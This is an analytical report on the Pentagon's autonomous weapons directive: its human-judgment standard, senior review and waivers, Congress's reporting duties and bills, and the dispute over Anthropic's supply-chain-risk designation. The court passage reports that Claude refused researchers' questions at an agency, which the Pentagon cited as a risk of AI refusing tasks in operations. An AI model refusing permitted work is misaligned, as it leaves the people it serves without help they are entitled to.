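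Tan also asks the Pentagon to decide where "agentic" AI belongs, meaning software that plans and carries out a series of actions. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". They support faster adoption of autonomy, but this change would tighten the directive, because software that directs many weapons would itself have to meet the standard and would normally face the senior review.

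Their proposal is unclear about which systems the directive would cover. They write that it would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but their definition is much narrower. A program like Lavender, which proposes targets for a person to approve, can lead to a kill without engaging a target itself, so it would fall under the broader statement but not the definition. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two.

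Covering such software would also clash with the January memorandum, in which Hegseth asked for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The senior review was made for weapons that change slowly. If officials had to repeat it for every new model, they would either miss the 30-day target or approve models they had barely examined.

No official appears to have publicly proposed a weaker duty of judgment, and officials tend to describe a stricter one than the directive contains. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in June that its new AI tools would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to Bloomberg. But such statements do not bind the people who write the update to the directive.

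An update to the standard could weaken the duty without seeming to by dropping the design rule but keeping the commander's responsibility. Commanders remain responsible for what happens under both the presidential memorandum and the targeting doctrine, and the memorandum does not mention human judgment. After such an update, a programme office could buy a munition that gave the commander no way to set its search area, and the commander would still answer for whatever it hit. Supporters could correctly reply that the law of war would forbid the commander to launch such a weapon over a town, but the Pentagon would then own a weapon that its commanders could not lawfully use there.

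### Gallego's objection

The main objection from Congress to a quick rewrite concerns the safety of American troops, their allies and civilians. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace. That would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by tricking a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

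The last step is the most original part of the letter, and it matters for faster reviews. An enemy who learned that a munition mistook a certain kind of lorry for a rocket launcher could steer the munition towards an allied convoy. The directive's trials against "adaptive adversaries" are meant to find such weaknesses, and they are hard to shorten because testers have to work out these tricks before an enemy does.

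Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk of enemies exploiting such incidents and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He requested answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, before the deadline.

Gallego's letter credits the directive with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", although the directive does not explicitly require a way to recall a munition in flight. He gives no example of an accident that led the United States to lose a base. Britain stayed in the Iraq war after an American Patriot battery shot down its Tornado, but a host government whose own civilians had died would probably face much more pressure at home to send American forces away.

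## Whether the senior review constrains anything

When Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth against an update that "disrupts rigorous reviews", he assumed that the Pentagon carries out such reviews. The directive does require a demanding review for the most autonomous weapons. Three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. But by 2022, almost ten years after the Pentagon created this senior review, no part of the department had triggered the full procedure. Since 2023, officials have refused to say whether any weapon has gone through it.

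### Which weapons need it

Every American weapon goes through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing rules, with their own tests and legal checks. The senior review is extra, or "something more", as the US Department of Defense described it in January 2023. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, four kinds of weapon do not need it:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if the Pentagon does not intend any of their modes to be autonomous;
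- operator-supervised weapons that attack "materiel" (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles with people in them against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself.

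Any other autonomous weapon needs the review. The exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, not on what the hardware could do. If the Army plans to use a launcher only against rockets aimed at its bases, the launcher is exempt. If the Army later wants to send the launcher forward to destroy enemy vehicles by itself, the Army needs approval for that use.

The restriction to "materiel" targets protects people less than it seems to. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) lists aircraft and vehicles among the objects that an exempt weapon may attack, and many of those have people inside. Without senior review, a supervised weapon could therefore shoot down a crewed bomber but could not target soldiers on foot.

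The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempted fewer weapons from senior review than the 2023 version does. To be exempt, a supervised weapon had to defend a crewed platform from on board, or a base with people in it. The 2023 directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and those used for "networked defense", in which the weapon may stand some distance from whatever it protects. Scharre points out that the old rule kept people close to the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. An operator many miles away depends on a communications link, and the 2023 directive does not specify what a supervised weapon must do if that link fails.

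The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a weapon would not choose new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator, but only for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The 2023 version drops that sentence. The result is probably the same, because a drone that the Pentagon intends to choose its own targets when an enemy jams it now has an autonomous mode and therefore needs the review. But designers have to work this out from the definitions.

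Under the 2012 directive, the review could also apply to a semi-autonomous weapon whose intended use fell outside the directive's stated policies. The Congressional Research Service still describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 directive exempts every weapon that is only semi-autonomous.

A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Scharre calls this a "particularly consequential addition" because it makes clear that modified weapons need fresh approval and indicates which modifications count. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", though. If the Army modified a tank-hunting munition to attack lorries as well, its targets would clearly have changed. If engineers retrained it on better pictures of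 the same tanks, it would probably keep its approval, even though the new software might make different mistakes.

### The two approvals

For the largest programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to move from technology work to full engineering. For smaller ones, it starts after the preliminary design review, when engineers have a basic design and have addressed the main technical risks. An office can therefore spend years on prototypes before it needs senior approval. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, so it excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

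The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, decide on formal development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In 2012 the same three officials decided at both stages: the under secretary for policy, an under secretary who ran both research and purchasing, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Scharre explains that the Pentagon split the combined research and purchasing job in 2018.

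All three must approve a weapon, so any one of them can stop it. They must verify seven things before development and seven before fielding, up from five and six in 2012.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it in the way the armed forces plan to use the weapon | Equipment, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
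| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within limits that match commanders' intentions | No separate check |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
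| Training and displays | No separate check | Crews and commanders have adequate training, and trained operators can understand the displays |
| The Pentagon's AI principles, for weapons that use AI | Plans exist | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the review |

The officials mostly judge a design and some plans before development, but they need evidence before fielding. The difference matters most for human judgment, because a design can include a stop button, but only trials with real crews can show whether anyone presses it in time.

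The two lists do not match, and this could matter for cheap drones. Before fielding, officials do not have to check separately that the weapon stays within limits of time and area, or that its planned use addresses the risk to bystanders. They would already have checked these points for a weapon that went through both reviews. But the directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop *and* field, which suggests that a weapon bought ready-made from a company needs only the second. The directive's general policy would still limit that weapon's time and area of operation, and lawyers would still consider the danger to civilians, but the three officials would not have to verify either point themselves.

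The checks rest on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", so the officials have a great deal of discretion. They could use it to set numerical limits, which the standard lacks. For instance, they might approve the loitering munition from the earlier example only for search areas of up to 25 square km and flights of up to 30 minutes. Commanders must use a weapon consistently with its approval, so a 12-hour search over 2,500 square km would then break the rules. The directive neither requires nor forbids such limits. If the reviewers do set them, they make the standard stricter one weapon at a time, in documents that the public cannot see.

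### The working group and the waiver

Scharre writes that under the 2012 directive an office with a new weapon did not know how to start a review, or where to ask whether it needed one. The 2023 directive sends review requests to the under secretary for policy through the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz then ran. It also sets up an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. When an office asks, the group tells it whether its weapon needs the review. The group also helps offices find problems in advance and supports the officials who make the decision.

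The advisory group's members come from the policy, purchasing and research offices, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the director of operational testing and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. Including the testing director is useful because that office's job is to find out whether weapons work in realistic conditions. But the group gives advice only "when requested", so an office that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt may never learn of its mistake.

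The directive also guards against such mistakes by requiring the acquisition chief to make offices record in writing why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box that offices must tick. The 2012 rules had no such step, so a weapon could go through the whole purchasing process without anyone asking whether the directive applied.

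The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for a waiver, or require a review after the emergency has passed. The under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can each request a waiver. The 2012 text listed three officials joined by "and", while the new one uses "or". Scharre infers that, in theory, the officials no longer all have to agree.

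This change weakens each reviewer's power to stop a weapon. Suppose the research chief and the vice chairman want a munition, and the policy chief refuses because the plans for using it near towns are vague. Under the 2012 wording, read literally, the policy chief would have had to join the request for a waiver. Now the research chief can ask alone, and the deputy secretary can overrule the refusal, so it no longer blocks the formal route. The practical effect may be small, since the deputy secretary outranks all of them and could already have pressed the policy chief to agree.

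A waiver removes only the two senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The weapon must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, be tested and have trained crews, but the senior officials do not have to verify any of this. Its users must still take appropriate care.

The legal review also survives a waiver, although less clearly than before. Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not remove it. The 2023 version omits that exception, so a waiver can cover the legal checks within the senior review. A separate clause still requires the service that buys a weapon to have lawyers examine it. However, the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on the legality of weapons that go to the senior review, and a weapon with a waiver might never go there. The buying service could then be the only one to review the weapon's legality.

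Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might go further than a waiver, since it could excuse a weapon from the tests as well.

### Four weapons in the flowchart

A flowchart in the 2023 directive uses four yes-or-no questions to determine whether a weapon needs the senior review. The questions are whether the weapon is only semi-autonomous or already has an approval, whether it is a supervised defence for places or platforms with people, whether it is a supervised defence for uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and whether it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. If any answer is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary purchasing rules, and if every answer is no, it needs the review. The table gives the results for four weapons, assuming that none has an earlier approval.

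| Weapon | Under the 2023 directive | Deciding clause | Under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode, with a crew able to stop it | No review | 1.2.d.(2)(b), defence of platforms with people on board | No review |
| A fire-and-forget missile that a pilot aims at a chosen aircraft | No review | 1.2.d.(1), semi-autonomous weapons | No review |
| A loitering munition that finds and attacks its own targets | Review before development and before fielding | 1.2.c, because no exemption applies | Review at both stages |
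| An autonomous interceptor that guards an uncrewed vessel, with a distant operator able to stop it | No review | 1.2.d.(3), defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Review at both stages |

A gun such as Phalanx is exempt from the senior review because it shoots at missiles, the crew can stop it, and the attack leaves only seconds to respond. If the Navy set it to fire automatically at people in the water, it would no longer be exempt, because the exemption covers only materiel, not people.

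The pilot's choice of target makes the missile semi-autonomous. But if the manufacturer added a mode in which the missile flew to a patch of sky and attacked any aircraft it found there, the missile would need the review, even if pilots almost never used that mode.

The loitering munition would need the review even if an operator watched it and could call off its attacks, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The office could avoid the review by having an operator select every target, but this would make the munition much less useful wherever the enemy jams radio links. Selecting targets this way would also put a person back into each attack, so the threat of the review can lead to more human judgment even if the review never takes place.

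The interceptor is the only one of the four whose result changed in 2023. Scharre noticed that its exemption from the review lacks a limit that applies when the same weapon defends people. A supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship is exempt only if it is for "local defense" against fast or massed attacks, while one that defends an uncrewed ship needs only to be for defence. A programme office could argue that a weapon is defending the uncrewed vessel when it destroys a missile boat 40 km away that has not yet fired. An official who objected would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "defending".

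The exemption also requires an operator who can stop the interceptor. On an uncrewed vessel, the operator must do this over a link that an enemy may jam. The weapon's class depends on its design, so it would probably stay exempt even while the link was down and nobody could supervise it.

Only one of the four weapons needs the review, and it is the one that the Pentagon has been least willing to discuss.

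### The record from 2012 to 2026

The earliest clear statement on the review's use came in March 2019, more than six years after the review began, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", as DefenseScoop later recalled. Breaking Defense (2023), which had received the statement, gave two possible explanations, both consistent with the word "required". Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or officials had waived the review for any that were.

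In 2022 Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). This makes the waiver explanation less likely, because an office would have had to conclude that its weapon needed the review before asking for a waiver, and Horowitz would probably have counted that as triggering the process. He still thought the policy had succeeded, because it had committed the Pentagon to human judgment and responsible behaviour. He may be right, since a rule can influence designers even if no weapon is reviewed, but that is hard to prove without any cases.

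Officials stopped answering after the reissue. In the summer of 2023 Horowitz told DefenseScoop that there were "lots of conversations" about different systems, but that he could not comment on any particular one. In September a spokesperson twice declined to comment on particular systems and did not explain why.

In between, in August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy gave the most informative answer on record. "We have started that process," the official told DefenseScoop, adding that it was hard to discuss "because it's not unclassified". The remark fits better with a review of a particular weapon than with the working group starting to meet, because Horowitz was already talking about the group in public and its meetings would not have been much of a secret. But an anonymous comment at a conference cannot establish that a weapon was under review.

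The same month, Deputy Secretary Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years and keep pace with China. Replicator looked like the first real test of the new procedure. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected it to force hard choices about which AI was trustworthy enough to use in weapons. He found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell him whether the department was formally assessing any such weapon.

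Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and the flowchart shows how that could be true of the whole programme. The directive does not cover unarmed scouting drones. Drones that only jam enemy radars are exempt from the review, as are armed drones whose operators choose the targets. Only drones that choose their own targets would need the review, and the Pentagon could have fielded thousands of drones without including any of that kind. A two-year deadline also favours designs that companies have already finished, which might need only the approval before fielding. Public records do not appear to show whether any Replicator drone went through the review.

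Official statements since then have not filled the gap. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is literally true, the Pentagon has fielded no AI weapon of the kind that needs the review. But the statement does not cover weapons still in development or weapons without AI, and a munition that recognises radar signals with conventional software could choose its own targets.

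The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, told a special forces conference in Florida that he could see AI choosing targets in the future. He said people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". The same article describes the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out use in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the company's AI in any way it considered lawful. The dispute shows that he wanted to keep the option of using it in fully autonomous weapons, but not that he had such a weapon ready.

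In his letter, Gallego asked, among other things, whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for these weapons, had staff to analyse harm to civilians during development and fielding. The review requires officials to consider the risk to bystanders before development, so the answer would have shown whether anyone did that work day to day. He did not ask how many weapons the review had approved, refused or exempted.

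The organisations that buy these weapons are also changing. Vincent reports that the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command was to consult Congress by 31 December 2026 on giving it "service-like" powers and authority to buy equipment. If Congress did not act, the defence secretary could delegate authorities he already had. The 2023 directive tells the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the Pentagon's agencies and field activities to submit autonomous weapons for review. A new command that bought its own weapons would not be on that list. Its weapons would still need approval under the general rule, but the command would have no clear duty to submit them unless the next version of the directive named it.

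### Why the record is so thin

Confusion probably explains part of the first decade's record. Offices did not know where to start a review, and the purchasing process did not make them ask. Allen's examples showed that some senior officers believed the policy required a human in every engagement, so they would have had no reason to propose a weapon that needed the review. Tan's account of continuing disagreement over definitions suggests that the 2023 text did not end the confusion.

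The confusion also makes the 2019 statement less reliable. If offices had no clear way to find out whether a weapon needed the review, the spokesperson could not have been sure that none did, and the statement might show only that nobody had asked.

Exemptions best explain the low number of reviews up to 2022. The Pentagon had mostly bought semi-autonomous missiles, whose operators choose the target, and supervised defences such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. The 2012 directive exempted both. On this view, the number was low because the United States was not buying weapons that the review covers, and it reflects neither laxity nor strictness. The 2023 exemptions are wider, so some weapons that would once have needed review no longer do, including the interceptor on an uncrewed vessel.

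But the office that wants a weapon usually makes the first judgment about its class. The long-range anti-ship missile that Saxon discussed shows how broad the semi-autonomous category can be. If offices stretched the category in other cases too, the exemptions would explain the record only because officials had applied them generously. The Pentagon does not publish its written reasons for each exemption, which would show whether this happened.

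**Deterrence** means that offices knew about the review and chose designs that avoided it. They might have added a step in which a person selects the target, or dropped an idea because two rounds of approval by very busy officials seemed too slow. The directive sets no deadline for a decision, which would make an office with a tight schedule more cautious. Whether this deterrence is good depends on what the office chose instead. The review had a good effect if it led the Army to give up an unreliable munition, but more civilians may have died if the Army gave up an accurate one and used artillery.

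There is no direct public evidence that the senior review deters officers from proposing weapons. Officers who wrongly believed that the weapons were banned would also have proposed nothing, so the lack of proposals on record could just as well be due to confusion about the policy.

Secrecy cannot explain the record before 2023, because officials said in 2019 and 2022 that there had been no reviews. Their refusal to answer in 2023 may mean that there had been at least one by then, and the anonymous official's remark in August also suggests this. But the Pentagon had reason to refuse even if there had been none. Once it expected reviews to begin, it had to refuse every question about them, because if officials denied reviews until one took place, their first refusal would reveal it. The refusal is therefore consistent with any number of reviews, including none.

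The Pentagon stopped saying whether any reviews had taken place just when the answer would have become useful. The 2023 changes should have removed much of the confusion, so if reviews had begun soon afterwards, that would have been good evidence that confusion had been the main obstacle.

The department has a reasonable case for hiding which weapons it has reviewed. An enemy who knows that a certain munition chooses its own targets can build decoys for it. Yearly totals would reveal much less, and they would do much to help distinguish between the explanations.

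| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Confusion | Few or no reviews before 2023, then a rise once offices had somewhere to ask |
| Exemptions | Many written exemption decisions whose reasons hold up, and few requests for review |
| Deterrence | Offices that asked the working group for advice, then dropped a weapon or added a human selection step |
| Secrecy | Finished reviews that the Pentagon has not announced |

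Congress may already be receiving some of this information, since it has ordered yearly reports on approvals and deployments. It has also required notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to a summary by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. No approval, refusal or waiver appears to have become public by early December 2026.

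Totals alone would still not show whether the review constrains anyone. Twenty approvals and no refusals might mean that the officials sign whatever reaches them, or that the working group had already turned the bad proposals away. To tell these apart, Congress would need to know how offices changed their proposals between first asking for advice and getting approval, for example by shrinking the search area, adding a new way to stop the weapon, or running another round of tests at night.

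## Whether the standard binds anyone

The standard and the senior review exist only in the Pentagon's own policy, so Congress depends on the Pentagon for information about the review. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can rewrite the standard or the review without consent from Congress or public comment. The president can order them to do so, as Trump did in June 2026.

That year, the AI company Anthropic and the Senate Armed Services Committee each tried to set limits on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon could not lift by itself. Anthropic tried to do so through a contract, and the committee through a bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. Neither had succeeded by early December.

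### A rule without outside enforcers

The directive is binding inside the department. A senior official can stop a programme office that has skipped a required step, and a commander can discipline an officer who uses a munition in ways its approval does not cover. But these checks work only as long as the department's leaders want to enforce the directive.

People outside the department have almost no way to enforce the standard. American courts sometimes make an agency follow regulations that it has published to protect individuals, but they rarely enforce internal guidance. If a tank-hunting munition destroyed a family's car, and it later emerged that the munition never had the senior review it needed, that fact would not help the family much in an American court. The main law that lets people sue the US government over wrongful deaths excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in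 a foreign country.

There is little public evidence on how well the Pentagon follows its own AI guidance. The best comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and published a review of ten military AI projects on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that GAO tested six tenets of "responsible AI" from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO did not test the human-judgment standard.

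GAO surveyed ten officials working on the projects, which include tools that identify targets on the battlefield. Most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, which is arguably a good sign, since a careful team should find some.

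These results are only loosely relevant to the directive. The ten projects are about 3 per cent of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some were at an early stage, when gaps in the requirements are easier to fix. The tenets also have less authority than the directive because, as review director Alissa Czyz pointed out, they come from a memo and not a department instruction. Officials may therefore take more care over a directive. The answers about monitoring are the most relevant, because the directive requires the armed services to monitor weapons in service for changes that could cause failures. Some weapons programmes may be just as unsure who will do that.

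A staff shortage may matter more than the document's rank. Officials told GAO that they could apply the guidelines better if they had more access to people who knew them. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teach the guidelines, and it had filled three by February 2026. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October, only eight days after the review came out.

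### A supplier's limits

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon has a contract that a court can enforce, so in principle the company could hold the department to a contractual limit on autonomous weapons even if the directive changed.

Hegseth moved to prevent this on 9 January 2026 by telling the department to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, Arms Control Today reported. Anthropic objected to two uses of its Claude models, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against these uses. On 27 February Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The label allowed the Pentagon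 to bar Anthropic's products from its own work and its contractors' work.

Anthropic's limit was stricter than the US standard, but it is unclear by how much. Human Rights Watch describes the company's red line as weapons that would select and engage targets with no human involvement. The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon counts a commander's decision to launch one as human judgment. If that decision also counts as involvement, hardly any weapon would cross Anthropic's line. If it does not, the line would bar Anthropic's models from loitering munitions that the Pentagon could approve under its own rules.

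After the break with Anthropic, Hegseth quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch. That phrase does little to protect the standard, because the directive is a policy, not a law. If the Pentagon put a company's model into a munition and waived the senior review, or first deleted the standard from the directive, the use could still be lawful, and the company then could not object under such a clause. A contract that also cited the directive would protect the supplier better, but only if it specified the 2023 text, because the Pentagon could otherwise change the supplier's rights by changing its own policy.

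Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. A federal court in California ruled for the company on 27 August. The judge held that the designation was not justified under the statute in that case, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court issued a permanent injunction against the designation under that statute.

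On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system, and the majority decided that this did not require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought hostile intent was required.

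The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

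The ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to limit the Pentagon's use of AI in autonomous weapons, though it did not decide whether the Pentagon may use AI that way. The court allowed the Pentagon to treat a company's restrictions on how its models are deployed as a supply chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that no company could keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to such a designation.

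The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide which lawful weapons the country uses, and that troops need software that will not refuse a task during a battle. But if suppliers cannot set limits, the public has to rely on the government's own, and the Pentagon can remove the limit in the directive.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

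### What Congress has required so far

Congress has not written the standard into law. Through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law that it passes every year, it has instead required the Pentagon to report on the directive. The Congressional Research Service lists three such duties:

- **Fiscal year 2024, section 251.** The Secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, describe it and explain the reasons.
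- **Fiscal year 2025, section 1066.** The Secretary must send the committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.
- **Fiscal year 2026, section 1061.** The Pentagon must notify the committees of any waiver issued under the directive.

*The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the research group LawAI, adds that the yearly reports must include weapons that received a waiver. The waiver notices must be written and unclassified, but the Pentagon can attach a classified annex.

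The duties require the Defense Department to inform Congress, usually after the fact. Hegseth could delete "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive and comply with section 251 by writing to the committees within a month. Members of Congress could then object, hold hearings or cut funding, but the deletion would already have taken effect.

The duties also have gaps. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to report when a waiver lasts longer than first predicted, and that the yearly reports might omit waivers from earlier years. They suggest that Congress require notice of extensions and regular updates on open-ended waivers. The Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created in January may be another gap. If the board excused a weapon from the directive's tests, the Pentagon could argue that it had acted under the January memorandum, had issued no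 waiver under the directive, and so did not have to notify anyone.

### The House and Senate bills for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The provisions largely follow a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and include substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the language. In the same bill, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it does not seem to have meant the rules as a ban.

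According to Arms Control Today, the Senate text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires only that weapons *allow* people to exercise that judgment. The Senate text would also require that weapons be both "designed and employed" in a way that lets commanders and operators take "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

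The committee also listed features that the weapons must have. Human operators must be able to supervise them and to intervene or end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control. The weapons must give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and must record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would write the senior review into law and set up a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

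Some of these features would be hard to reconcile with weapons that the directive allows. An operator cannot supervise or manually control a loitering munition while it hunts for tanks in an area where the enemy jams radio links. If officials read the list literally, the Pentagon could field that munition only where the link worked. A looser reading would accept a munition that ends its own mission after a set time and that someone can supervise until it loses contact. The committee's support for wider use of autonomy favours the looser reading, but the list gives critics a much better basis for objecting than the word "appropriate" does.

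The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. Basumallik and colleagues quote its main condition, that the update must "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force". The update must also include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending that use. The Pentagon could apparently meet these requirements even if it dropped the design rule.

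| | 2023 directive | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow it | Policy must preserve human command responsibility | Personnel must exercise it |
| Stopping a weapon | No explicit duty to make a munition recallable in flight | Policy must identify who is responsible for ending the use of force | Operators must have a way to intervene or end an engagement |
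| Senior review | Required for some weapons | Left mostly to the Pentagon's update | Required by law |
| Waiver of the review | The deputy secretary can grant one | Left mostly to the Pentagon's update | Not directly addressed |
| Who can change the rule | The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary | The Pentagon, within the conditions set by Congress | Congress |

The House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not passed its own, S. 4784. An attempt to start debate on it failed on 14 July, and the Senate has not taken it up since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise instead. In early December those talks were in their final stage, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the compromise with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives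 Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

The compromise could contain either text on autonomous weapons, a mixture, or neither. If Congress does not enact a bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the committees start again. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. If the bill fails this winter, the Senate language could therefore have a better chance next year, although a new bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

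### Whether the phrase belongs in law

The main reason to write the standard into law is that the Pentagon could then no longer drop it alone. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that keeps people central to decisions about using force. His support carries some weight because he is not very worried about the coming revision of the directive, so he isn't backing a law out of fear that the policy will collapse.

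Codifying the standard would also change what the Pentagon's AI contracts allow. If a statute required human judgment, a contract for "any lawful use" would not cover uses without it, and the supplier could refuse them without adding a limit of its own. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's complaint about a company's restrictions, but the Pentagon would find it much harder to present a refusal to help break a statute as a supply chain risk.

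The argument against the bill is that Congress would write into law a term that nobody has defined. NOTUS observes that the Senate text does not detail what the required judgment would look like. The committee's list of features helps, but it describes equipment more than judgment. An air-defence console could have a stop button, good data and full records and still leave its operator only two seconds for each target. The duty to "ensure" that personnel exercise judgment might cover that case, but only if two seconds is too short for an "appropriate" level of judgment, and the bill provides no test for deciding that.

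Courts would probably not give the standard a stricter meaning. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit held in the Anthropic case that judges should read ambiguous wording in the government's favour because of national security. A court that read "appropriate" this way would accept almost any level of judgment that the Pentagon could defend. Officials could then say that Congress had approved their standard, and campaigners might find it harder to win a definite minimum later.

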